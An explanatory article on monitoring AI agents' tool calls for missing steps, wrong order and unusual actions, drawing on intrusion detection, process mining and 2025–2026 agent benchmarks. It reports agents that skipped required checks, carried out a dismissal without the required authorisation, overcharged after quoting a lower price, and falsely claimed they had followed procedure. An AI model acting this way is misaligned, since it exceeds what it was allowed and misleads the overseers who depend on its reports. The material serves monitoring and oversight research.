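# Checking an AI agent's actions against its expected behaviour: missing steps, wrong order and unusual actions

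## What does it mean to check an agent against its expected behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. The tools let it query databases, edit files, send messages or move money. Checking an agent against its expected behaviour means comparing its actions with a description of how the task should go and flagging any differences. The program that does this is called a monitor, and the description is called the expected-behaviour model. It can consist of written rules, a plan for the task, or statistics from earlier runs. Security researchers tried this kind of checking on computer users in the 1980s and on operating-system programs in the 1990s, and from about 2000 other researchers applied it to office procedures such as insurance claims.

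An agent works in a loop. It receives an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools with specific arguments, for instance to look up order 1182. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next call, repeating this until it gives a final reply instead. One attempt at a task is a run, and the ordered record of its calls and results is the trace. During a run, a monitor has only a prefix of the trace, meaning the part recorded so far. Monitors mostly watch the tool calls because an agent's reasoning has no outside effect except through them, as Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

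### Three kinds of deviation

A customer-service agent might handle refunds in five steps: verify the customer's identity (V), look up the order (L), check the refund policy (P), issue the refund (R) and send a confirmation (C). V and L can come in either order, but P, R and C must then follow in that sequence. Five steps can be arranged in 120 orders, and only two are valid for this agent: V L P R C and L V P R C. A deviation is any way a run differs from both.

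| Run | What happened | Kind of deviation |
|---|---|---|
| V L R C | The agent never checks the policy | Omission |
| V L R P C | The agent checks the policy after paying | Order violation |
| V L P R R C | The agent pays twice | Out-of-pattern action |

An omission is a required step that the run does not contain. In an order violation, the run contains the step, but another step that should have come after it came first. Out-of-pattern actions are a looser category. They include a second payment, a refund of $900 on a $40 order, forty order lookups within a minute, or a call to a tool unrelated to refunds, such as one that exports the customer list. These actions have only one thing in common, which is that they are rare or absent in the expected behaviour for the task.

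While a run is under way, it may be too early to label a deviation. After V L R, the agent has paid without checking the policy, which is an order violation if P happens later and an omission if it never does. After V L P R, the confirmation is missing, but nothing has gone wrong yet. Longer and messier traces need a systematic way to decide which steps the agent skipped and which it added. The usual method is trace alignment, which finds the step-by-step match between the trace and a valid run with the lowest total penalty for mismatches.

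### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can sit between the model and its tools and hold each proposed action until the action passes a check. Xiao and colleagues built such a system, ContrAgent. One of their examples is a rule that requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. If an agent has the approval but proposes to pay $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. It then sends the agent a short message with the reason and, where there is one, the step to take first, so the agent can repair the run. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes LivePlan, a monitor that maps each action to a phase of the workflow. LivePlan blocks a proposed action that skips a phase without authorisation or continues a loop, and has a language model write guidance for the next attempt. Checking actions before they run delays every call, and a mistaken block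 stops legitimate work.

Other monitors check the run after each step or every few steps. *Cadence* describes a language model that inspects the trace at fixed intervals while the agent keeps running. A slow check therefore doesn't delay the agent, but if the agent issues a refund at step four and the monitor flags it at step six, the money has already been sent.

A check after the run comes too late to prevent anything, though staff may still be able to reverse a payment. But some rules can only be checked against the complete trace. For example, an agent can meet the rule "Every refund gets a confirmation" at any point before the session ends, so a missing confirmation isn't a violation until then. By contrast, an agent breaks "No refund before a policy check" as soon as it issues a refund without one. ContrAgent uses the same compiled rules to block calls in live runs and to score recorded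 runs.

### Why single actions and final results are not enough

Some faults are visible in a single call. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested a retail policy that requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Agents built on then-frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke this policy even though their instructions stated it explicitly. In the test scenario, the customer was instructed to call a refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. A monitor can catch this violation by comparing one argument of the refund call with the order record.

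A list of allowed tools cannot catch V L R C in the same way. The agent has permission to make each of those four calls, and the arguments may all be correct. The refund is wrong because no policy check came before it, and the list contains no information about that. The refund tool usually won't reject the call either. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with nearly the same steps as the refund example, plus a separate eligibility check. Its refund tool deliberately pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, because a real payment service would do so too.

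Some experimental evidence also suggests that blocking bad actions one at a time does little for the task as a whole. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports one experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single, unreplicated study, as the reviewers stress, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

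Checking only the result fails for a different reason. Suppose the customer is owed the full price and the agent pays it without checking. The right amount reaches the right person and the final reply is the same, word for word, as after a proper run. Neither the reply nor the state of the database gives the omission away. (It becomes visible in the payments only when the check would have changed the amount, for instance by deducting a restocking fee.)

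Mohammadi copied scripted correct runs of an agent, planted one fault in each copy, and had language models judge the results. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the fault did not change the agent's reply. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged these runs as often as the originals. No judge could tell them apart from that text alone, because it is the same for the good run and the bad one. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. The evidence for this second result is thin, since it comes from one simulated desk and one fairly small model.

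The reply still needs checking even when a judge reads the steps. When Mohammadi instead added an invented promise to an otherwise correct run, the step-checking judge reliably caught one of the promise's four wordings but almost always missed the other three.

### Origins in computer security and business processes

This kind of checking was first applied to people. In 1980 James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, first published in 1986 and in a journal in 1987, is based on the premise that a break-in shows up as abnormal use. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the field, calls the paper seminal. Systems in this tradition kept a statistical profile of each user and flagged behaviour that did not fit it.

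Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, monitored programs rather than users. They recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as "open" or "read") that the mail program sendmail made while it handled 112 varied test messages, and stored which call followed which within a short window. About 1,500 such pairs were enough to describe more than 1.5 million calls. A new run's score is the share of its pairs that are not in the stored set. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. Real attacks scored lower, between 0.3% and 5.3% with the longest window. The method requires records of normal runs but no knowledge of any attack. It needs enough normal runs to avoid false alarms, but too broad a definition of normal lets attacks through.

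Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, took the opposite approach and specified what each sensitive program should do, based on the program's function and the site's security policy. A monitor then reported any violations. Ko and colleagues published a fuller version in 1997. This approach also works without knowing the vulnerabilities in advance, but someone has to write the specifications.

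Process mining, developed at Eindhoven University of Technology from 1999, added the structure of the whole task. It extracts a model of a procedure from event logs and compares later cases with that model, a comparison known as conformance checking. In *Process Mining and Security*, van der Aalst and de Medeiros pointed out that fixed-length patterns of the kind Forrest's group used cannot represent steps that may happen in parallel, as V and L can. They derived a model of a web shop from acceptable purchases. The model accepted a new purchase whose exact sequence was not in the log, and it flagged another in which the customer's order went through without the "Provide Password" step, the same kind of omission as in V L R C.

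Monitors for language-model agents can likewise take their model of expected behaviour from written rules, as Ko did, or from past runs, as Forrest and colleagues did. They can also derive it from the user's request. That option hardly existed for sendmail, because users didn't give it instructions in ordinary language.

### Deviation and harm

A run can deviate without doing damage. For example, an agent that looks up the order twice departs from V L P R C but loses only a fraction of a second. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, distinguish descriptive models, which record how people usually work, from prescriptive models, which set out how they should work. Hospital staff must be free to leave the normal flow of actions when a case is urgent, so a departure from a descriptive model may be the right response. They found that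 users sometimes need to deviate even from prescriptive models in rigid workflow software.

Mohammadi's experiment with the support-desk agent suggests how quickly stricter rules can add flags. A language model chose the agent's steps in 60 runs, and a checker with eight rules passed 47 of them. Another rule, which required the tools in a fixed sequence, flagged 27 of those 47, although it had flagged none of the clean scripted runs. Some of the 27 may contain faults that the eight rules cannot detect. Even so, a rule that raises no alarms on clean scripted runs can flag more than half of the apparently acceptable runs when a real model chooses the steps.

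An agent can also cause harm without deviating from its expected behaviour. If it performs V L P R C correctly for a thief who has the customer's password, it has followed the procedure. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss the equivalent case, an intruder using someone else's account. The size of a deviation is also an unreliable guide to harm. In their data, a mail-forwarding loop caused by an innocent configuration error produced 2.3% mismatches, while one successful attack produced 0.3%.

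### How researchers score a monitor

Deviation and harm do not always coincide, so a monitor should be judged by how well its flags match the runs that were truly bad. Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other. In Mohammadi's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The judge that read only replies had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four types of fault that never altered the reply, but only because it flags many runs of that sort, faulty or not. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on their faulty copies, which gives zero for those four types.

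Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly bad, and it depends heavily on how common bad runs are. If p is the proportion of bad runs, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The step-checking judge had an overall recall of 86% and no false alarms in 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). If 5% of 10,000 runs were faulty, the judge would catch about 429 of the 500 faulty runs, but at a 3.6% false-alarm rate it would also flag 342 sound ones, and precision would fall from 1.00 to about 0.55. If only 1% of runs were faulty, precision would fall below 0.2.

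Many monitors give each run a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. AUROC summarises such a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad run scores higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound runs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not change with the proportion of bad runs, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how many of a deployed monitor's alarms will be false.

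## How often do agents skip steps or take them out of order?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who re-examined runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule on the way. They re-scored three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. But many of the violations were false statements to the customer, so the share of successes with a skipped step is lower.

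### Correct results, broken rules

Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user. They then test each run for four kinds of consistency:

- policy compliance: the agent's actions obey the policy
- policy faithfulness: its statements about the policy match the policy
- data faithfulness: its statements about prices, dates and so on match the tool results
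- execution consistency: the actions it claims match the actions it took

Two further tests cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each test gives the whole run a 1 or a 0. The stricter success score is the product of the benchmark's own score U and the six test results, in the order above:

U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_df · I_ec · I_intent · I_qf

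A single failed test therefore turns a success into a failure.

| Model | Domain | Reported success | Success under all six tests | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
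| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain. GPT-5's most common violation was breaching policy compliance (35% of its violations), while Kimi's was misstating the policy (48%) and Mistral's was inventing or miscalculating data (28%). Compliance breaches occurred in 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63, or about 11%, 15% and 28% of each model's successful airline runs. Even these figures overstate how often agents skipped checks, because the category also includes forbidden actions and decisions.

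An agent can skip a required step and still reach the expected result. In one Kimi run, a customer moving to a cheaper flight asked for the refund on a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking again, although the policy requires confirmation. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the gift card was the expected payment method. In a Mistral run, the agent quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's consent and then charged $209. A monitor that checked only for a confirmation before the payment would have passed that run.

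The benchmark also lists the tool calls each task needs. On average, GPT-5 and Mistral left out 0.23 to 0.30 of these calls per task, and Kimi left out about 0.7. These averages include failed runs, where a missing call may have caused the failure.

### Omissions and order violations

Studies that examine only tool calls measure omissions more directly. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four open-weight models on written business procedures. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, agents gave the correct answer after calling fewer than half of the expected tools in 2.1% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In a procedure for vetting business customers, such runs made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. When a server released the instructions one step at a time, the overall rate fell to 0.2–0.3%. Part of the drop is due to the design, since the server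 withholds each step until the agent reports that the previous one is complete.

The threshold of half the tools is lenient. In the refund example, the run V L R C skips the policy check but still contains four of the five steps, so it would count as following the procedure. The order of the steps also doesn't affect the measure.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used finer checks, each of which requires a particular call, forbids one, or fixes the order of two. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each and failed 10,895 checks. In 76% of these failures, a required call was missing or an ordering rule referred to a call that the agent never made. At most 24% of the failures, then, were cases where the agent took both steps but in the wrong order. Some of the calls were counted as missing because the agent made them with the wrong arguments.

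By contrast, *AgentLTL* (2026) found that overall step order was the weakest area for every model it tested. The findings may differ partly because studies classify the same failure differently. If an agent issues a refund without ever checking the policy, it breaks the rule "policy check before refund", and a study can count that as either a missing step or an order violation. Omissions are probably more common than pure order violations, but nobody has measured the ratio using a consistent way of counting them.

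When agents skip a step, it is often the check on their own work. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 122 runs in which a coding agent's change passed the tests despite a flawed process, and lists missing verification among the faults in 94% of them.

These counts depend on someone deciding which steps a task requires. Anand and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the checks from procedural manuals and, separately, a formal model of the permitted sequences. They then used a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to search for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two gave different results. A language model proposed repairs, and the team left out any cases that remained unresolved. Only 285 of 703 generated tasks were included in the benchmark. The team inspected every task that passed the automatic validation, removed a few, and found none in which the checks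 and the formal model contained the same invented rule.

### Checks that agents skip or ignore

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer policies than those in τ-bench, which are a few pages long. Its benchmark has 65 office tasks set in ten fictional companies, each with mock email, chat and other services, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short, such as asking the agent to deal with today's unread email according to the handbook. Task builders altered the approvers, thresholds and deadlines in every handbook, so an agent has to read the version it is given.

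Grading uses 824 small programs that inspect the files, messages and records an agent leaves behind. Of these, 592 check for something the handbook requires and 232 check for something it forbids. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, passed 36.2% of runs, and most frontier configurations passed fewer than 25%. A month earlier the best score was 21.9%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Its score would have been about 46% if runs that failed only one criterion had also counted as passes. Agents often did nearly the whole job but missed a single requirement, frequently an approval or a hold.

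These scores don't measure how often agents skip steps. The programs check the end state, so an agent that skips a check but happens to reach the right result still passes. An agent can also fail for other reasons, such as filling in a spreadsheet badly. To study how agents followed the procedure, Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and described recurring patterns, but didn't count them.

Sometimes an agent skips a check and acts as if it had passed. One pharmacy task required laboratory results no more than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, whose name included the date. A monitor could catch this omission because the trace contains no call that reads the laboratory result.

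Other agents make the required check but act against its result. A finance handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000. Opus 4.8 needed to establish the role of the person who had posted the approval for a $7,500 item, so it looked up five user profiles. The poster was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. In its reasoning, the model then mistook the analyst for the company's controller, and it cleared the item. The trace contains every expected step in the right order, so a monitor would have to compare the lookup's result with the agent's next action to find the fault.

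In a personnel task, a vice-president ordered an immediate dismissal, but the handbook required written authorisation from one of two other people. In one run, GPT-5.5 searched for that authorisation, noted that there was none, and carried out the dismissal anyway.

In nearly all the failed runs, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini described its work on the pharmacy case as strictly in line with the procedure. A monitor therefore can't accept the agent's summary as evidence that a step took place.

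The grading uses no model judge, so the same end state always gets the same verdict. The criteria still depend on how the experts in the field who built the tasks interpreted the handbook. They revised criteria that a correct reading could not satisfy, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between people labelling the same runs independently.

### Unauthorised actions and missing checks

The dismissal can be described as acting without authority or as disregarding a required check. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, separate the two by whether the user authorised that type of action. If a user asks whether a transfer of 5,000 yuan is possible and what it would cost, an agent that sends the money has exceeded its authorisation, which they call a goal violation. If the user asks for the transfer and the agent submits it without confirming the recipient's account, the amount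 and the fee, the violation is procedural. Doing steps in the wrong order is also a procedural violation, such as cancelling a flight before confirming that the replacement has a free seat.

A monitor needs different models of expected behaviour to detect unauthorised transfers and missing confirmations. The user's request may be enough to reveal an unauthorised transfer, but the monitor can detect a missing confirmation only if it has a rule that transfers need one.

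HINTBench contains 596 traces with 978 labelled faults. The percentages in its error tables imply that 201 of these are procedural and 161 are goal violations, or 21% and 16%. The team planted most of the faults in sound traces and balanced the types, so these shares don't show how often agents make such errors in normal use. The labelling rules also reduce the procedural count. Annotators ask in a fixed order whether the action was authorised, whether the system supported it, whether the agent had its facts right, whether it followed the process and whether it tracked the results correctly. The first failure determines the label, so a step with both a false fact and a skipped check counts as factual.

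Three annotators independently accepted or rejected each of 1,147 candidate traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept only the traces that all three accepted. This makes the final labels more trustworthy, but it removes the ambiguous cases that a deployed monitor would have to handle.

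GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed about 48% of the procedural faults, even though a flag within three steps of a fault counted as finding it. They found and correctly labelled only 17% and 12% respectively, and they mislabelled about one in six as goal violations.

That result matters for the corrupt-success figures because they come from a GPT-5 judge. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 89% of them. They also confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt airline successes it had flagged. These checks measured how often a reported violation was real, but not how many violations the judge missed. The judge had an easier task than the models in HINTBench because it received the written policy and the expected outcome. If it still missed a substantial share of violations, the true rates of corrupt success are higher than the reported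 27% to 78%.

### Deviations in past runs

A monitor that learns expected behaviour from past runs will also learn from some of these deviations, even if it is trained only on successful runs. Of 1,000 successful runs of the business-vetting procedure, between 310 and 490 would lack more than half of the expected tool calls, and a monitor trained on them would treat the shortcut as normal.

Even rare deviations in the training data can prevent some monitors from detecting skipped steps. If the training data for the refund agent include one run that skips the policy check (V L R C), a monitor like the one Forrest and colleagues built for Unix programs will store every pair of calls in that run, and later runs that skip the check will produce no mismatches. A monitor that takes frequency into account can still flag a shortcut found in 2% of runs, but it will have trouble flagging one found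 in 40%.

Schabert and Peters tried to replace their lenient threshold with a requirement that the agent call every necessary tool. The benchmark doesn't list the necessary tools for each task, so they inferred them from correct runs. When they used runs that had the full procedure in the prompt, agents that received one step at a time appeared to follow the procedure less well. The result reversed by a similar margin when they used the step-by-step runs instead.

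## How is a run compared with a model of the task?

Once someone has decided which steps a task requires, a program can compare runs with them using conformance checking, a method from process mining. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs et al., 2025) sorts the main techniques into three groups: testing a run against separate rules, replaying it on a model of the process, and aligning it with the closest valid run. Separate rules, such as a temporal-logic formula that requires a policy check before any refund, don't have to cover the whole task. Replay and alignment need a process model, which formally describes every valid run. People can write this model by hand, or a program can learn it from past traces.

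### Token replay

The most common process model in this research is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between steps through holding points called places. A step can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. It then removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place leading out of it. A net for the refund agent starts with two tokens, one for the identity check (V) and one for the order lookup (L). The policy check (P) needs a token from V and another from L. It then produces the token that the refund (R) needs, and R produces the one that the confirmation (C) needs.

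Token replay runs a trace through the net and counts the tokens produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining (r). In V L R C, the first two steps go through normally. R then needs a token that only P could have produced, so the program adds an artificial one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end, the two tokens that P should have consumed are still in the net. The totals are p = 6, c = 5, m = 1 and r = 2, and the standard score is

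fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p) = ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 2/6) ≈ 0.73

A run that fits perfectly scores 1.

Replay is fast because it goes through the trace once, but its token counts give a coarse diagnosis. L V R P C, where the agent checks the policy after paying, produces one missing token at R and one remaining token. L V P R R C, where the agent pays twice, produces the same counts. An analyst has to check which place holds the remaining token to tell the two apart. Trace alignment identifies the skipped or extra step directly.

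### Trace alignment

An alignment matches the trace with one complete valid run, move by move. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, define the moves as follows:

- synchronous move: the same step occurs in the trace and in the valid run
- model move: the valid run has a step that the trace lacks, so the agent skipped it
- log move: the trace has a step that the valid run lacks, so the agent added it

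Under the standard penalties, a synchronous move counts as 0 and every other move counts as 1. The optimal alignment has the lowest total penalty over all valid runs. In the table, ≫ marks the side that has no matching step.

| Run | Trace side | Model side | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L R C | L ≫ ≫ R C | L V P R C | 2 |
| L V R P C | L V ≫ R P C | L V P R ≫ C | 2 |
| L V P R R C | L V P R R C | L V P R ≫ C | 1 |

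In the first run, the agent skipped V and P. In the third, it issued an extra refund. In the second, it did the policy check too late. Alignments have no move for a step in the wrong place, so the late check appears once as skipped and once as extra. To report an order violation, a monitor has to detect that both moves concern the same step.

The second run has another alignment with a cost of 2. In this one, R is the extra step, P matches, and a later R is skipped. On this reading, the agent made an extra payment and skipped the required one. *I Will Survive* (Raun and Awad, 2022) mentions such ties as a known weakness of alignments, because the choice between explanations with the same cost can be arbitrary.

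The closest valid run may be implausible. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) gives an example from a travel-permit process, where the closest path through the model had a probability of only 0.32% and included two administrative steps that were absent from the trace. When an auditor balanced each path's likelihood against its distance from the trace, the diagnosis was instead that the employee had submitted the payment declaration after the trip started rather than after it ended.

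Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. Each point combines a position in the trace with a state of the process model, and each move leads from one point to another. The refund model has seven states, from nothing done to confirmation sent, and the trace L R C has four positions (at the start and after each step), which makes 28 points.

The usual search algorithm is A\*, described in *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020). At each point, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the point with the lowest sum. The estimate must never be too high, or the search could miss the best alignment. For L R C, a simple estimate counts the required steps that don't appear in the rest of the trace. At the start these are V and P, so the estimate is 2. Matching L costs nothing and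 leaves the sum at 2. Treating L as an extra step costs 1 and raises the estimate to 3, since L would then be missing as well. That branch has a sum of 4, so the search finishes at a cost of 2 without returning to it.

### Distance and severity

To compare runs of different lengths, analysts convert the cost into a fitness score, which Rehse and colleagues define as 1 minus the cost divided by the worst-case cost. In the worst case nothing matches, so every step in the trace is extra and every step in the shortest valid run is missing. For the refund agent:

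fitness = 1 − cost / (trace length + 5)

| Run | Fault | Cost | Fitness | Weighted cost | Weighted fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L R C | No identity or policy check | 2 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.71 |
| L V R P C | Policy check after payment | 2 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.84 |
| L V P R R C | Refund paid twice | 1 | 0.91 | 20 | 0.65 |

In an unweighted alignment, the double payment scores best of the three runs, although it is the most certain to lose money. The alignment counts the edits that would make a run valid, which has little to do with how much harm the run did. In a long procedure, a single skipped step also barely lowers the score. If an agent skips one step of a 50-step procedure, its fitness is 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99, whichever step it was.

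Operators can correct for this by assigning their own costs. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some activities as milestones, with a very large penalty for skipping them. The weighted columns in the table use a cost of 5 for skipping V or P, 20 for an extra refund and 1 for every other mismatch. The double payment now scores worst and the late policy check best. The weights also break the tie in L V R P C in favour of the explanation that the agent paid without first checking the policy. Treating the policy check as skipped and then done too late costs 6, while treating the refund as extra would cost 21.

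These weights are judgements about harm, and neither the trace nor the process model contains them. A monitor can also ignore the total and raise an alarm on particular moves, such as any skipped P or any extra R. This avoids treating many harmless moves like one harmful one, since twenty harmless extra lookups would add as much to the total as a second refund.

Changing the weights can't reveal a fault that doesn't show in the step names. A run that refunds $900 on a $40 order is still recorded as V L P R C, so its cost is 0. *Conformance checking* (Dunzer and Matzner, 2019) reviewed 37 publications and found that most techniques considered only the order of steps. A few added conditions on data to the process model. Such a condition could require that the refund not exceed the order total.

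### Steps that can happen in any order

If the process model allowed only V L P R C, a run that looked up the order first would count as having two deviations even though nothing was wrong with it. The fixed-sequence rule that added so many flags in Mohammadi's support-desk experiment was a model of this kind. A partial order avoids the problem by specifying only the precedence that matters. For refunds, it requires V and L before P but allows those two steps in either sequence, so neither sequence counts as a deviation.

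Sometimes the log doesn't show the order of the steps. Many agents can request several tool calls in one turn, and the software may execute them at the same time. *FoldA* (2025) notes that the usual alignment techniques impose a sequence on such events even when the events don't depend on each other. In *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*, Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster (2025) treat one step as earlier than another only if it ended before the other began. Steps that overlap stay unordered when the program aligns the trace.

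This works well when V and L overlap, but it is too lenient when P and R do. The log is consistent with the required order, so the alignment shows no deviation. But the agent issued the refund before it had the result of the policy check, so the result can't have influenced the decision. For pairs like this, a monitor needs a separate test that the check finished before the refund started.

Coarse timestamps cause a similar problem. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) gives the example of a hospital case in which staff recorded only the hour. The insurance check and the treatment plan are both marked 14:00, and two later steps are both marked 15:00. The events could have happened in four orders, only one of which follows the process model. One simple approach treats all four as equally likely, which gives a conformance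 of 25%. Another accepts the case because at least one order is valid. Both approaches introduced a severe bias in the paper's experiments. The paper's method estimates the probability of each order from the other cases in the log, weights each order's conformance by that probability, and adds up the results. It reduced the average error by 59% compared with the best earlier method.

These estimates are more useful for auditing many runs than for making a decision about one. If agents checked the policy first in 95% of earlier runs, that is only weak evidence that they did so in a particular run, which may be an exception. The software that executes an agent's calls can usually record when each call starts and ends, which removes most of the uncertainty with little extra work.

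### Comparing a run before it ends

A complete alignment makes every unfinished run look faulty. After V L, the agent has done nothing wrong, but the cost is 3 because P, R and C are missing. A prefix alignment avoids this. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (Schuster and Kolhof, 2021) defines it as an alignment whose model side may stop at any state from which the process can still finish. V L and V L P R then each have a cost of 0. V L R has a cost of 1, because nothing the agent does later can put a policy check before that refund.

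A monitor that checks proposed actions can add each proposed call to the prefix, compute the new alignment cost and hold the call if the cost has risen. The cost of an optimal prefix alignment never falls as more steps arrive, so a deviation the monitor has found doesn't disappear later.

The explanation can change as the run continues, however. After V L R, treating P as skipped and treating R as extra each involve one deviation. If the agent now checks the policy, treating R as extra still involves one, but treating P as skipped involves two because the late check becomes an extra step. After the confirmation, both involve two. A monitor that sends its explanation to the agent or to staff could therefore report a skipped check at one step and an unwanted payment at the next. With the weights from the table, the skipped-check explanation has the lower total weight throughout.

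At the end of the run, the monitor switches to a complete alignment, which counts a missing confirmation as a deviation. Schuster and Kolhof leave open how a program should decide that a run is complete. A monitor that starts partway through a run has no record of the beginning. *Conformance Checking for Trace Fragments Using Infix and Postfix Alignments* (Schuster, Föcking and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to fragments from the middle or the end of a trace.

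### Computing cost

The search is trivial for a procedure as small as the refund, but hard in general. Schwanen and van der Aalst proved that computing alignments is PSPACE-complete for the workflow nets that are standard in process mining, even those that can always finish properly. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete for process trees, which are simpler models made of nested sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks. NP-complete problems are probably easier, but they still have no known fast solution. If each activity appears only once in the tree, as in the refund example, the time needed grows only polynomially.

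Parallel steps cause much of the difficulty. Ten steps that can happen in any order have about 3.6 million possible sequences and 1,024 intermediate states, and the search combines each state with each position in the trace. Siddiqui and colleagues represent parallel steps without listing all their sequences. Their method was faster than an earlier one when a process had many parallel steps, but needed more computation when it had few.

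A monitor can also reuse earlier work during a run. Schuster and Kolhof keep the search results after each event and continue from them when the next event arrives. They add two shortcuts. If the process model allows the new step next, the program appends a synchronous move without searching. It also stores the results for prefixes it has already seen, since many runs begin the same way. With both shortcuts, the program was faster than the plain method on all four sets of real event data. The first shortcut alone slowed it down on one set, where it rarely applied.

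Raun and Awad accept approximate answers to gain speed. They generate a finite list of valid runs in advance and store it as a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. Their algorithm was ten times faster than the best existing method for prefix alignments in some cases, and about a thousand times faster in extreme cases. But a finite list can't include every number of repetitions. If the list allows a loop only once, a run that legitimately goes through it three times will have no exact match, and the monitor will report a deviation.

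### From messages and tool calls to named activities

Turning an agent's trace into the letters V, L, P, R and C takes a good deal of work. The trace contains tool names, arguments, results and free text, and somebody has to decide which of these count as which step. According to Dunzer and Matzner, conformance checking is possible only if every event in the log has a case identifier, an activity label and a timestamp.

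Choosing a case identifier for an agent's run takes some thought. Suppose a customer asks for two refunds in one session and the agent performs V L P R C L P R C. If the monitor treats the session as one case, the last four steps, including a second payment, are extra. If it splits the trace by order number, the second refund lacks an identity check unless the monitor counts V for both refunds. *AgentLTL* represents each tool call as a typed event linked to specific entities, which makes such a split possible.

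Activity labels are easiest to assign when a tool has a single purpose. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, developed a vocabulary of 24 actions for retail customer service and had two isolated instances of a language model label the same 32 traces. The instances found 499 and 491 actions. They agreed on all 185 that began with a tool call, and simple rules based on tool names recovered the same 185. But those 185 were only about 37% of the total, and the rest were in the agent's messages, where all the disagreements occurred.

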